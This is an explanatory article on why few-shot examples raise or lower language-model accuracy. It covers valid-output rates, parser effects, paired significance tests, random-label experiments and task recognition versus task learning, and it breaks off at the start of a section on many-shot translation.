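# Why few-shot examples help large language models on some tasks and hurt them on others

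## Few-shot prompting and how its effect is measured

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a handful of solved examples before the question in a large language model's prompt. The examples change the text the model reads before it answers, but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples. Adding examples can raise a model's test score by tens of percentage points (pp), but it can also lower the score, sometimes on the same test.

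### One prompt, with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt for sorting news by topic might look like this:

```
Name the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology.
Reply with the topic only.

Article: The central bank raised its main interest rate on Thursday.
Category:
```

The first two lines are the instruction. The model continues the text after the last colon, and the right continuation is "Business". With two examples the prompt becomes:

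```
Name the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology.
Reply with the topic only.

Article: The goalkeeper saved two penalties in the final.
Category: Sports

Article: Voters in the island republic chose a new president.
Category: World

Article: The central bank raised its main interest rate on Thursday.
Category:
```

Each solved pair is called a demonstration or an example, and the four permitted answers are called labels. The instruction and the last article are the same in both versions, so any change in the answer comes from the added text. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design, adding a fixed set of examples to one base prompt before the question. Its sets hold 100, 200 or 300 examples, although the method is called few-shot.

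Examples also lengthen the prompt. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured about 1.2 tokens per English word. The figure differs by language and by model.

A person can check a model's reply by reading it, but a test with hundreds of articles needs a program, called a parser, to do this. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, ran a prompt of this pattern with zero to eight examples on 200 news articles. They define the parser as a function that returns either one of the four labels or a parse failure. A reply such as "this concerns monetary policy" is a parse failure, although a human reader might accept it. The valid-output rate is the share of replies from which the parser can read a permitted answer.

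### Where the method came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made few-shot prompting widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of solved cases. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and compared three kinds of prompt: an instruction only, an instruction with one example, and as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. They also noted that an instruction alone is sometimes unfair, because a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres, for instance, cannot know which columns to include. So examples may mainly show the form of the answer.

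A year later Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, questioned whether GPT-3 learned from its examples. They had it translate French into English and scored the output with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. On the version they took to have 13 billion weights, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3 without any examples. OpenAI's prompt format with ten examples scored 27.9, and adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. They concluded that examples mostly point the model to a task it has already learned. The evidence covers only one language pair, and on a smaller version of the model the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher than the bare one, 25.1 against 23.5.

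Instruction tuning then made examples optional. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers fine-tune a model on many tasks at once, using training items that each consist of an instruction, a query and an answer. The tuned model follows instructions even for tasks outside that training. It can still use examples, but the prompt already states the task, and adding them may or may not improve its answers.

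### The tasks, and the SIB-200 test

Whether it pays depends partly on what the model has to do. Seven types of task come up repeatedly in the research:

| Task type | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic classification | A sentence about a penalty shoot-out → "sports" |
| Outcome classification | A court decision → "claim denied" |
| Extraction | A court decision → every law and article it cites |
| Question answering | "Which river runs through Vienna?" → "the Danube" |
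| Summarization | A ten-page report → one paragraph |
| Translation | A French sentence → the same sentence in English |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Two pens cost 3 euros. What do ten cost?" → the working, then "15 euros" |

The two court examples follow the tasks that Ovcharov set in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026).

Much of the evidence on topic classification comes from a test called *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It uses English sentences that professional translators had already put into some 200 languages. Four native English speakers sorted the English sentences by topic, and each translation took the label of its original. The test part has 204 sentences on seven topics: science/technology (51), travel (40), politics (30), sports (25), health (22), entertainment (19) and geography (17). Because the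 sentences are the same in all 205 languages and dialects, a gap in scores between two languages cannot come from one having harder sentences.

The four annotators of SIB-200 agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of them labeled a sentence about the heart pumping blood as science and the other two labeled it as health, and the lead annotator had to settle 314 such conflicts among 2,009 sentences. Some answers scored as errors on SIB-200 are therefore defensible. The task is still learnable, since a model that Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned on the English training sentences reached 92.1%.

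### The few-shot effect as a paired difference

The few-shot effect is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score on the same test items, in percentage points (pp). Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights on the Ukrainian version of SIB-200. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 119 sentences right (58.3%) without examples and 114 (55.9%) with them, an effect of −2.5 pp.

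Five sentences are not many, and the first thing to ask is how far chance alone could move the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from all the questions that someone could have asked. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items is then

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 204 items, an accuracy of 50% carries an uncertainty of ±6.9 pp and an accuracy of 80% one of ±5.5 pp. This is the 5 to 7 pp that Ovcharov gives for SIB-200. Halving it would take four times as many sentences.

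The difference between two accuracies is more uncertain than either accuracy alone if one treats them as separate experiments. Two scores of 70% on 204 items give a difference with an interval of about ±9 pp, which is larger than most reported effects. But both prompts use the same items, and an item that is hard without examples tends to be hard with them. Miller's formula for paired data subtracts this shared variation. If the right and wrong answers under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to ±4 pp.

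McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, applies the same idea to right-or-wrong answers. It counts only the items that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. Let *b* be the number it gets right only without examples, and *c* the number it gets right only with them. If examples made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the test computes how probable a split at least as lopsided as the observed one would then be. Suppose a model gets 8 fewer of 204 sentences right with examples, a drop of about 4 pp. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If *b* is 30 and *c* is 22, the drop is the same, but such a split would occur by chance about a third of the time.

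In the tokenizer study, Ovcharov ran seven models on SIB-200 in four Slavic languages and reported 12 of the 28 comparisons as significant after correcting for multiple tests. One of those 12 p-values is too low when checked by hand. Llama 4 Maverick lost 3.8 pp on Czech, or about 8 sentences, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this loss. With a loss of 8 sentences, the lowest p-value possible under the exact test is about 0.008, which would require all the changed answers to have gone from right to wrong.

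Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain as small as 4 or 5 points would take at least 700 articles, but they had 200. The paired test estimates how the result might vary with other test items, but it doesn't account for the choice or order of examples, which can also change the score. Luo and colleagues cite work in which reordering the examples took a model from near-random to state-of-the-art performance on some tasks.

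### Accuracy as a product of two rates

An answer can be wrong because the model chose the wrong label, or because the parser could not find a label at all. When an unreadable reply counts as an error, the two causes separate exactly:

accuracy = valid-output rate × accuracy among valid replies.

If 180 of 200 replies are readable and 135 of those are right, overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, or 135 out of 200. The invented numbers below show what this identity implies for a weak and a strong model given the same examples.

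| | Valid-output rate | Accuracy among valid replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Weak model, few-shot | 0.98 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Strong model, zero-shot | 0.99 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Strong model, few-shot | 0.99 | 0.86 | 85% |

The few-shot effect is +32 percentage points for the weak model and −4 for the strong one. Among readable replies, both models do slightly worse with the examples. The weak model still gains overall because 40% of its replies were unreadable without the examples, and making nearly all of them readable outweighs this small loss. The strong model had almost no unreadable replies, so its overall score falls.

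Studies differ in how they score unreadable replies. *TIPS* (2026) counts them as errors and reports the share of valid replies separately. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves them out of its scores, which matters little there because 98.49% of the replies were valid. For the invented weak model, leaving them out would turn the gain of 32 pp into a loss of 2 pp.

Comparing accuracy among valid replies can also mislead, because the two prompts produce valid replies for different sets of articles. If the 60% of articles for which the weak model gave valid replies without examples were the easy ones, adding examples brings in harder articles, and accuracy can fall from 0.90 to 0.88 even if the model judges no article worse than before.

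Valid-output rates as low as 0.60 occur in small models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that answers from the 1.7-billion-weight version of EuroLLM, a European model, could not be parsed for 97.6% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC Challenge. The 9-billion version had no parse failures. In Ovcharov's 12-model comparison, Mistral 7B scored 6.9% on the Ukrainian SIB-200 sentences without examples and 54.4% with them. Random guessing among the seven topics would score about 14%, so the zero-shot score is probably due more to replies in the wrong form than to an inability to identify the topics.

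The valid-output rate also depends on the parser. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser could not read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies to the five-example prompt, and rewriting the parser cut this to 2%. The model's F1 score rose from 0.256 to 0.785 on the same replies. This score measures how well the model finds each label without false alarms, averaged over the four labels. They say the first parser failed because the model had become wordy, but this does not fit their code. That parser, as printed, accepts a label anywhere in the reply and would have found "World" in the wordy reply they quote as typical. The quoted reply is also longer than the 20-token limit they set. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear, and their scores for this model deserve less trust than the rest.

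## What examples tell a model about the form of the answer

Every example gives a model two kinds of information. The format signal is the form of the answer, meaning its length, wording and layout, and the set of labels the test permits. Label information is whatever the example shows about which inputs get which answers.

In the news prompt above, the pair "The goalkeeper saved two penalties in the final" and "Sports" gives almost no information about the labels, because the topic is obvious, but it does show that the answer is a single capitalised word with no explanation. An article about a chipmaker's quarterly profit could be Business or Science/Technology, so an example that labels it Business shows how this test separates the two categories. The SIB-200 sentence about the heart pumping blood, which some annotators labelled science and others health, is also a borderline case.

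A list of the four permitted labels is format information, because it shows which answers the parser will accept but not which label a story about a chipmaker should get. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the information appears in the instruction or in an example. "Reply with the topic only" is format information, and "file company results under Business" is label information. Researchers can separate the two by giving the examples wrong labels, which keeps the form of the answers but breaks their link to the inputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), random labels lowered scores only slightly.

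### The argument from form

The case for format as the main benefit of examples rests on three premises:

1. The model can already do the task.
2. Without examples, it often replies in a form that the parser cannot read.
3. One example is enough to correct the form.

If all of this holds and the example changes nothing else, the whole gain comes from a higher valid-output rate.

If this argument is right, the first example should correct the form of the answer and produce nearly all of the gain, and adding more examples should leave the score flat. A clear instruction about the form should work as well as the example, and a model whose replies are readable from the start should gain nothing.

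### Zero to eight examples on AG News

Dwivedi and Soni tested the shape directly. Their 200 articles come from a collection called AG News, and they gave five models 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
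| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (second parser) | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

With up to five examples, Llama 3.1 8B behaves much as the argument predicts. Its score rises 34 points with the first example, doesn't improve with the second, and then drops slightly. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.59 without examples and 0.82 to 0.91 with two.

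At eight examples the score falls almost back to where it started, which the argument does not predict. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model's context capacity. That can't be literally true, because eight short news items fill well under 1% of the 128,000 tokens this model accepts. They also ran only one selection of examples at each count, so their results can't show whether the drop came from the number of examples or from an unlucky selection.

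Dwivedi and Soni conclude that Llama 3.1 8B could already sort the articles but could not express the answer without an example to follow. A bigger gap in the evidence for this model is that they publish parse-failure rates by number of examples only for Llama 3.3 70B. If the first example corrected only the form, the smaller model must have given roughly 80 to 110 unreadable replies out of 200 without examples, depending on how the F1 score treats them. That is plausible for a small model, but a model that gave readable, wrong labels could have the same score. If form was the problem, the instruction to reply with the category name had not fixed it.

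The two hosted models, Gemini Flash Lite from Google and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, never gave an unreadable reply, regardless of the number of examples. Their best gains were 0.036 and 0.052, neither statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.12). This fits the argument, although 200 articles are too few to rule out a real gain of that size.

The other two Llama models scored lower with examples. Llama 4 Scout dropped from 0.877 to 0.695 with one example, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.907 to 0.635 with two. Examples that only corrected the form of the answer could not have lowered these scores. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the 70B model's drop to worse choices of label, because their second parser found a label in all of its replies to prompts with zero to three examples.

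Some of the wrong labels may be failures of form, which a valid-output rate of 100% can hide. The second parser, as printed, returns the first label word it finds, in upper or lower case, so a reply that begins by mentioning world markets and ends with "Business" would count as World. Replies also stopped at 20 tokens, so a wordy one might end before giving the label. Dwivedi and Soni report that one to three examples made this model's replies longer.

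The size of the few-shot effect also depends on the parser. Going from zero to five examples lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 54 points with the first parser and 12 with the second. The first parser's failure rate rose from 19.5% without examples to 40% with one and 76% with five.

The first parser would fail on a variant spelling such as "Science & Technology", but such spellings cannot explain most of these failures. With five examples, 152 replies failed, and only 51 of the 200 articles belong to that class.

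### Counting the replies that change

What Dwivedi and Soni had to infer for the 8B model, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, counted. They ran four models with and without five randomly chosen examples and sorted every reply into one of three groups. Some replies fell outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" where only positive and negative exist. Others gave a permitted answer in a wording their program did not recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". The rest were readable. They then followed each test item from one prompt to the other and split the change in accuracy into three parts, each divided by the number of items:

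- Label space: items that went from an answer outside the set to a right answer, minus items that went the opposite way.
- Label format: the same count for answers in an unrecognised wording.
- Discrimination: among items readable both times, those that went from wrong to right minus those that went from right to wrong.

By these definitions the parts must add up to the few-shot effect. On 1,000 AG News articles the results, in percentage points, were:

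| Model | Label space | Label format | Discrimination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10.1 | +9.2 | −3.0 | +16.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +7.2 | +7.2 | −3.0 | +11.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.7 | +2.1 | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +10.9 | +0.6 | −2.2 | +9.3 |

The whole gain came from improvements in the form of the replies. Among the replies that were readable both with and without the examples, the examples corrected 2.4% to 4.4% and made 5.6% to 6.7% wrong, depending on the model. All four models got slightly worse at choosing between the topics, as in the invented table of the previous section, but still scored higher.

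The most extreme case was Mistral 7B on TREC, a test in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a location or a number. Without examples, only 9.4% of its replies were readable and its accuracy was 6.0%. With five examples, 86.0% of its replies were readable and its accuracy was 65.1%.

The split is less reliable on other tasks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the three parts total 18.6 points, but the reported gain in accuracy is 36.3. On AG News, the parts and the reported gains agree to within 1.4 points. Discrimination was also positive on some tasks that compare two texts. On pairs of medical questions, it added 9.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the examples there improved more than the form of the answer.

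Long and colleagues also gave every example a wrong label, which hardly changed the share of replies that became readable. On AG News, that share was 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with correct labels and 23.5% with wrong ones.

Their results do not support the prediction that the gain stops after one example. Average accuracy over nine classification tests peaked at five examples for three of the models and was highest at 15, the most they tried, for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. One likely reason is that a single example can show the layout of an answer but only one of the permitted labels. Fewer replies were readable when all five examples had the same label than when the labels were mixed.

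A single example can leave the form of the answers intact but make them much less accurate. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 did far worse with one example on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, because its predictions collapsed to a single class. Models will also adopt meaningless labels. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that when examples were labelled with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words.

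In free-text tasks, the form of the answer is largely its style. Long and colleagues tested this on SamSum, a collection of chat conversations with short summaries, using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Five examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's score from 26.4 to 32.3. When they rewrote the example summaries in a formal style with the same meaning, the score fell to 27.6, so most of the gain had come from matching the casual style of the reference summaries.

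### Instructions in place of examples

If examples mainly show the form, an instruction describing the form should be able to replace them. Long and colleagues compared the two by adding a sentence listing the permitted labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine tests (seven for Llama 2).

| Model | Neither | Label list | Five examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
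| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For the first three models, the list did as well as the examples, and adding examples to the list added 0 to 3 points. Llama 2 did better with the examples. The list raised its share of readable replies from 76% to 87%, and the examples raised it to 97%.

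Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found the same exception with the same Llama model in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They had noticed that, without examples, chat models tended to open with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that" or to add explanations, which their scoring program could not handle. So they wrote a second set of instructions that focused on the form of the answer and tried it on four tests.

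One of these was XQuAD, where the model reads a passage in one of 12 languages and copies out the answer to a question. The original instruction was to give the answer as it appears in the passage. The new one added that the answer should be a single entity, name or number, not a sentence.

Under the original instruction, four examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 score on XQuAD from 45.3 to 68.2 and GPT-4's from 44.0 to 73.2, on a scale of 0 to 100. Both models did better with the new instruction and no examples than with the original instruction and four examples. With the new instruction and four examples, GPT-3.5 scored 72.2 and GPT-4 scored 79.3. The gain from examples therefore shrank from 23 points to at most 4 for GPT-3.5, and from 29 points to at most about 6 for GPT-4.

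Adding examples to the original instruction raised Llama 2-Chat's score from 18.8 to 38.9, and with the new instruction the model still needed examples in most languages. Zhang and colleagues also put the words "This is very important" before the new rule, so the emphasis may explain part of the new instruction's effect.

These models are from 2023. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured the form of the answer separately from the task. It tested six models that take sound recordings as well as text, on tasks such as transcribing speech or naming the speaker's emotion. Each prompt also set a rule for the form, such as answering in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. Some prompts stated the rule, and others left the model to work it out from the examples. The table shows the percentage of replies that obeyed the rule.

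| Model | Rule only | Rule and one example | One example, no rule | One to eight examples, no rule (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1 | 98.6 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8 | 98.0 | 72.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 91.1 | 58.5 | 82.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5 | 98.5 | 33.8 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking on) | 98.7 | 99.7 | 69.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1 | 55.7 | 22.6 | 40.0 |

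Adding one example to a stated rule helped, as expected from the argument, at least for models that had trouble with the rule. Phi-4-Multimodal went from 60% to almost 99%, with no further gain from more examples. But Qwen2-Audio stayed below 60% regardless of the number of examples.

An example alone was a poor substitute for a written rule in four of the six models, while Phi-4-Multimodal and BLSP-Emo did better with the example. DeSTA2.5-Audio followed a written rule 95% of the time, but only a third of the time when given a single example instead. This makes sense because one answer can fit many rules. "ANGRY" could mean that all answers go in capitals, or only that this label has that spelling. For the four models that did better with the rule, an example helps mostly by confirming it.

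Accuracy stayed mostly flat as the number of examples grew, while compliance with the rule rose. Piao and colleagues extracted each answer from the reply before scoring it, so a reply in the wrong form could still count as correct. With the strict parsers used in the earlier studies, some of this improvement in form would have appeared as a gain in accuracy. This difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement between studies about whether examples help.

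They also tested which part of an example matters, using two of the models and prompts with no written instruction. Shuffling the answers among the examples did not change how well the models followed the format. They then blocked the models' attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of its prompt, to one part of the examples at a time. Accuracy at naming the emotion or the speaker's gender fell to almost zero when they blocked the example answers, but stayed clearly above zero in three of the four cases when they blocked the example recordings. Without an instruction, the permitted labels appeared only in the example answers.

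### When a model does not follow the instruction

A written rule helps only if the model obeys it, and this is still a problem for some recent models. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSEA*, translated XQuAD and four other tests into Southeast Asian languages and ran them without examples. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, did much worse at copying answers from a passage than its other results would suggest:

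| XQuAD, F1 | English | 4 high-resource languages | 8 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 73.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 |

High-resource languages here are those with plenty of training text, such as Thai and Indonesian. Lao and Khmer are among the low-resource languages.

Han and colleagues examined the errors and found that GPT-5.6-Luna often paraphrased the answer when it should have copied it. The score counts the words that the reply shares with the reference answer. If the passage has "heavy rain" and the model writes "strong rainfall", it gets 0. "Flooding caused by heavy rain" gets 0.57, because only two of its five words match.

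Poor understanding of the passages probably doesn't explain the result. The model tied for the best translation scores in the study and got 96.4% on school mathematics in English. Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller open model, beat it on XQuAD in English with a score of 84.7.

Unlike in the usual case of a missing format signal, the prompt did tell the model to extract the answer directly from the text, but it did not specify how much text to extract. GPT-4 scored 44.0 under a similar instruction in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, before they specified that the answer should be a single entity, name or number. A more specific instruction might recover some of GPT-5.6-Luna's lost points, but Han and colleagues did not try one.

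Other models in the study made a similar mistake with numbers. Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai have their own digits, and models often answered in Western digits when the passage used the local ones. The number was right, but its digits didn't match those in the passage.

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), instruction-tuned models followed simple instructions less reliably when the answer options were labeled in a different style, and three examples only partly fixed this. But Han and colleagues found that three examples raised the scores of most of the models they tried on question answering and summarization, and they attribute this largely to the examples showing the expected form of the output.

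## What examples tell a model about the labels, and when this misleads it

Labels in examples can show a model which task to do or teach it a rule for assigning labels. Most large models can already sort film reviews into positive and negative, so a few labelled reviews only have to show that this is the task. But a model cannot know in advance that a chipmaker's results are labelled Business in a particular test, so it has to learn this rule from the examples.

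Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. By their definition, a model that only recognizes the task uses the inputs and the answers in the examples but ignores which answer goes with which input:

p(answer | question, pairs) = p(answer | question, inputs, answers)

If a model uses the examples only to recognize a task it already knows, shuffling their labels would not make its predictions worse, but the model also could not learn a new rule from them. In task learning, the pairing of inputs with labels changes the prediction, so correct examples can teach the model something and wrong ones can mislead it.

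### Examples as evidence about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain task recognition as a by-product of learning to predict text. Every training document has a hidden type, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer the document's type.

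The same skill then works on prompts. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In simplified form, the prediction is a weighted sum over all the concepts from training:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies a concept's weight by the example's probability under that concept. Concepts that fit the examples badly lose weight exponentially as examples accumulate, until the right concept has nearly all the weight.

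A prompt is an odd document, though. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump is misleading evidence about the type of text. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still settles on the right concept θ* if, for every rival concept θ,

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

KLⱼ measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for the j-th token of an example, and the sum runs over all the example's tokens. The right-hand side bounds the error from the start of each example and the jumps between examples. Longer examples add more terms on the left, so they identify the concept better. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the right concept occurs in it.

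Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. The models failed on five other concepts absent from training, so the examples could only select among concepts the models had already learned. In some settings, the models were less accurate with a few examples than with none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the prompt's distracting structure. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

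The Bayesian account has trouble explaining sensitivity to order, because the order of independent examples carries no information about the task. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models as a source of expert judgment, cites a more formal objection. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's average prediction must stay the same as it learns from data drawn from its own predictions, but language models violate this requirement. The account is probably best read as an approximation, but a useful one for working out how much an example contributes.

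### How much one example is worth

Suppose a model has to classify an article about a software company's profits. Rule A puts such articles under Business, and rule B puts them under Science/Technology. Annotators make exceptions, so whichever rule they follow holds 95% of the time. The prompt contains one example, an article about a chipmaker's quarterly profit. The table shows, with invented numbers, the probability the model gives to Business for the software article.

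| Instruction | Weight of rule A at the start | No example | Example labelled Business | Example labelled Science/Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 50.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Clear | 0.99 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 80.5% |

With the ambiguous instruction, an example labelled Business raises the weight of rule A to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95,

and the probability of Business to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If the instruction already says to file company results under Business, the same example adds less than one point.

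The last column shows the effect of an article that the annotators labeled Science/Technology as an exception. Under the clear instruction, this example lowers the probability of Business by 13.6 points, far more than a typical example can raise it. The model would still answer Business, but a second exception would lower the probability to 24% and change the answer. When the instruction already makes the task clear, examples can still mislead the model even though they have little to add.

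A learner that weighs evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average, because exceptions are rare in a fair sample of examples. So if adding examples lowers a model's accuracy over many test items, and the longer prompt is not the cause, either the examples were a poor sample of the test or the model gave them too much weight.

### The random-label experiments

If examples only help a model recognize the task, wrong labels should do little damage. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. It used six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each in two ways. Replacing every label in the examples with a random one from the permitted set generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The largest loss was almost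 14 points, for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J on the sentiment of financial news.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The kind of input and the set of labels therefore mattered more than how the inputs and labels were paired.

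The program always took the most probable of the permitted labels as the answer, so these gains, unlike those on AG News, could not have come from making more replies readable. Even randomly labelled examples must have improved the choice among the labels, as one would expect if they helped the models recognize the task.

The 2022 paper concluded that, in a strict sense, the models do not learn new tasks from examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagreed in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They repeated the random-label experiment with the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tests, using every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the right label, whereas the earlier study considered only the label it chose.

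Random labels almost always lowered the probability of the right label when the correctly labelled examples had worked at all. For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average log-likelihood of the right label fell by 0.80 on AG News, 0.51 on film reviews and only 0.04 on the sentence-pair test MRPC. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of 0.80 means that the geometric mean of the probability fell to about 45% of its former value.

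Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier study missed this:

- It did not look at probabilities, which can fall a long way before the chosen label changes.
- It used 16 examples, and the damage from random labels grows with more.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- Some of its scores may have been close to guessing, where wrong labels have little left to spoil.

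The first reason helps reconcile the two results. With two labels, the probability of the model's answer can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the answer. Random labels can therefore do almost no harm when only the predicted label matters, even though the model is using the pairing between inputs and labels.

Kossen and colleagues also tested a task that no model could have met in training. They took private messages between two of the authors and asked which one had written each message. The Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and larger models and more examples both improved the results. This is better evidence for task learning than the random-label test, since a model may know in general what it means to attribute a text to a writer but could not know how these two people write.

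### Task recognition and task learning by model size

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They compared three kinds of example:

| Examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | Recognition and learning |
| Random labels from the permitted set | Recognition only |
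| Correct grouping, but with meaningless labels such as 0 and 1, and no description of the task | Learning only |

With random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 was about 10 points above guessing. With meaningless labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with meaningless labels as with correct natural ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved but did not reach its accuracy with natural labels.

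The 2022 result holds best for models with 13 billion weights or fewer, the size that study mostly used. As models grow, accuracy rises with correct labels but not with random ones.

Still, the meaningless-label test requires fairly little learning, because a model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones only needs to learn that 1 means positive. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping the pattern back to a known concept might count as an advanced form of task recognition. They also found less improvement on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the model has more to learn than the name of the category.

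*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during training. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did with examples. An adaptive ensemble of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

Most of these experiments used models from 2020 to 2023. Newer models easily pick up unfamiliar labels, as *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found with "foo" and "vex", but a model can use the labels without learning which inputs they belong to. Recent tests in which the model doesn't already know the rule give better evidence of whether it has learned this.

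### Translation into languages the model barely knows

One such test is translation into languages with very little training text. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, put between 0 and 1,000 translated sentences in the prompt and asked four models to translate a new one. Their score, chrF++, measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. With randomly chosen examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had these scores when translating from English:

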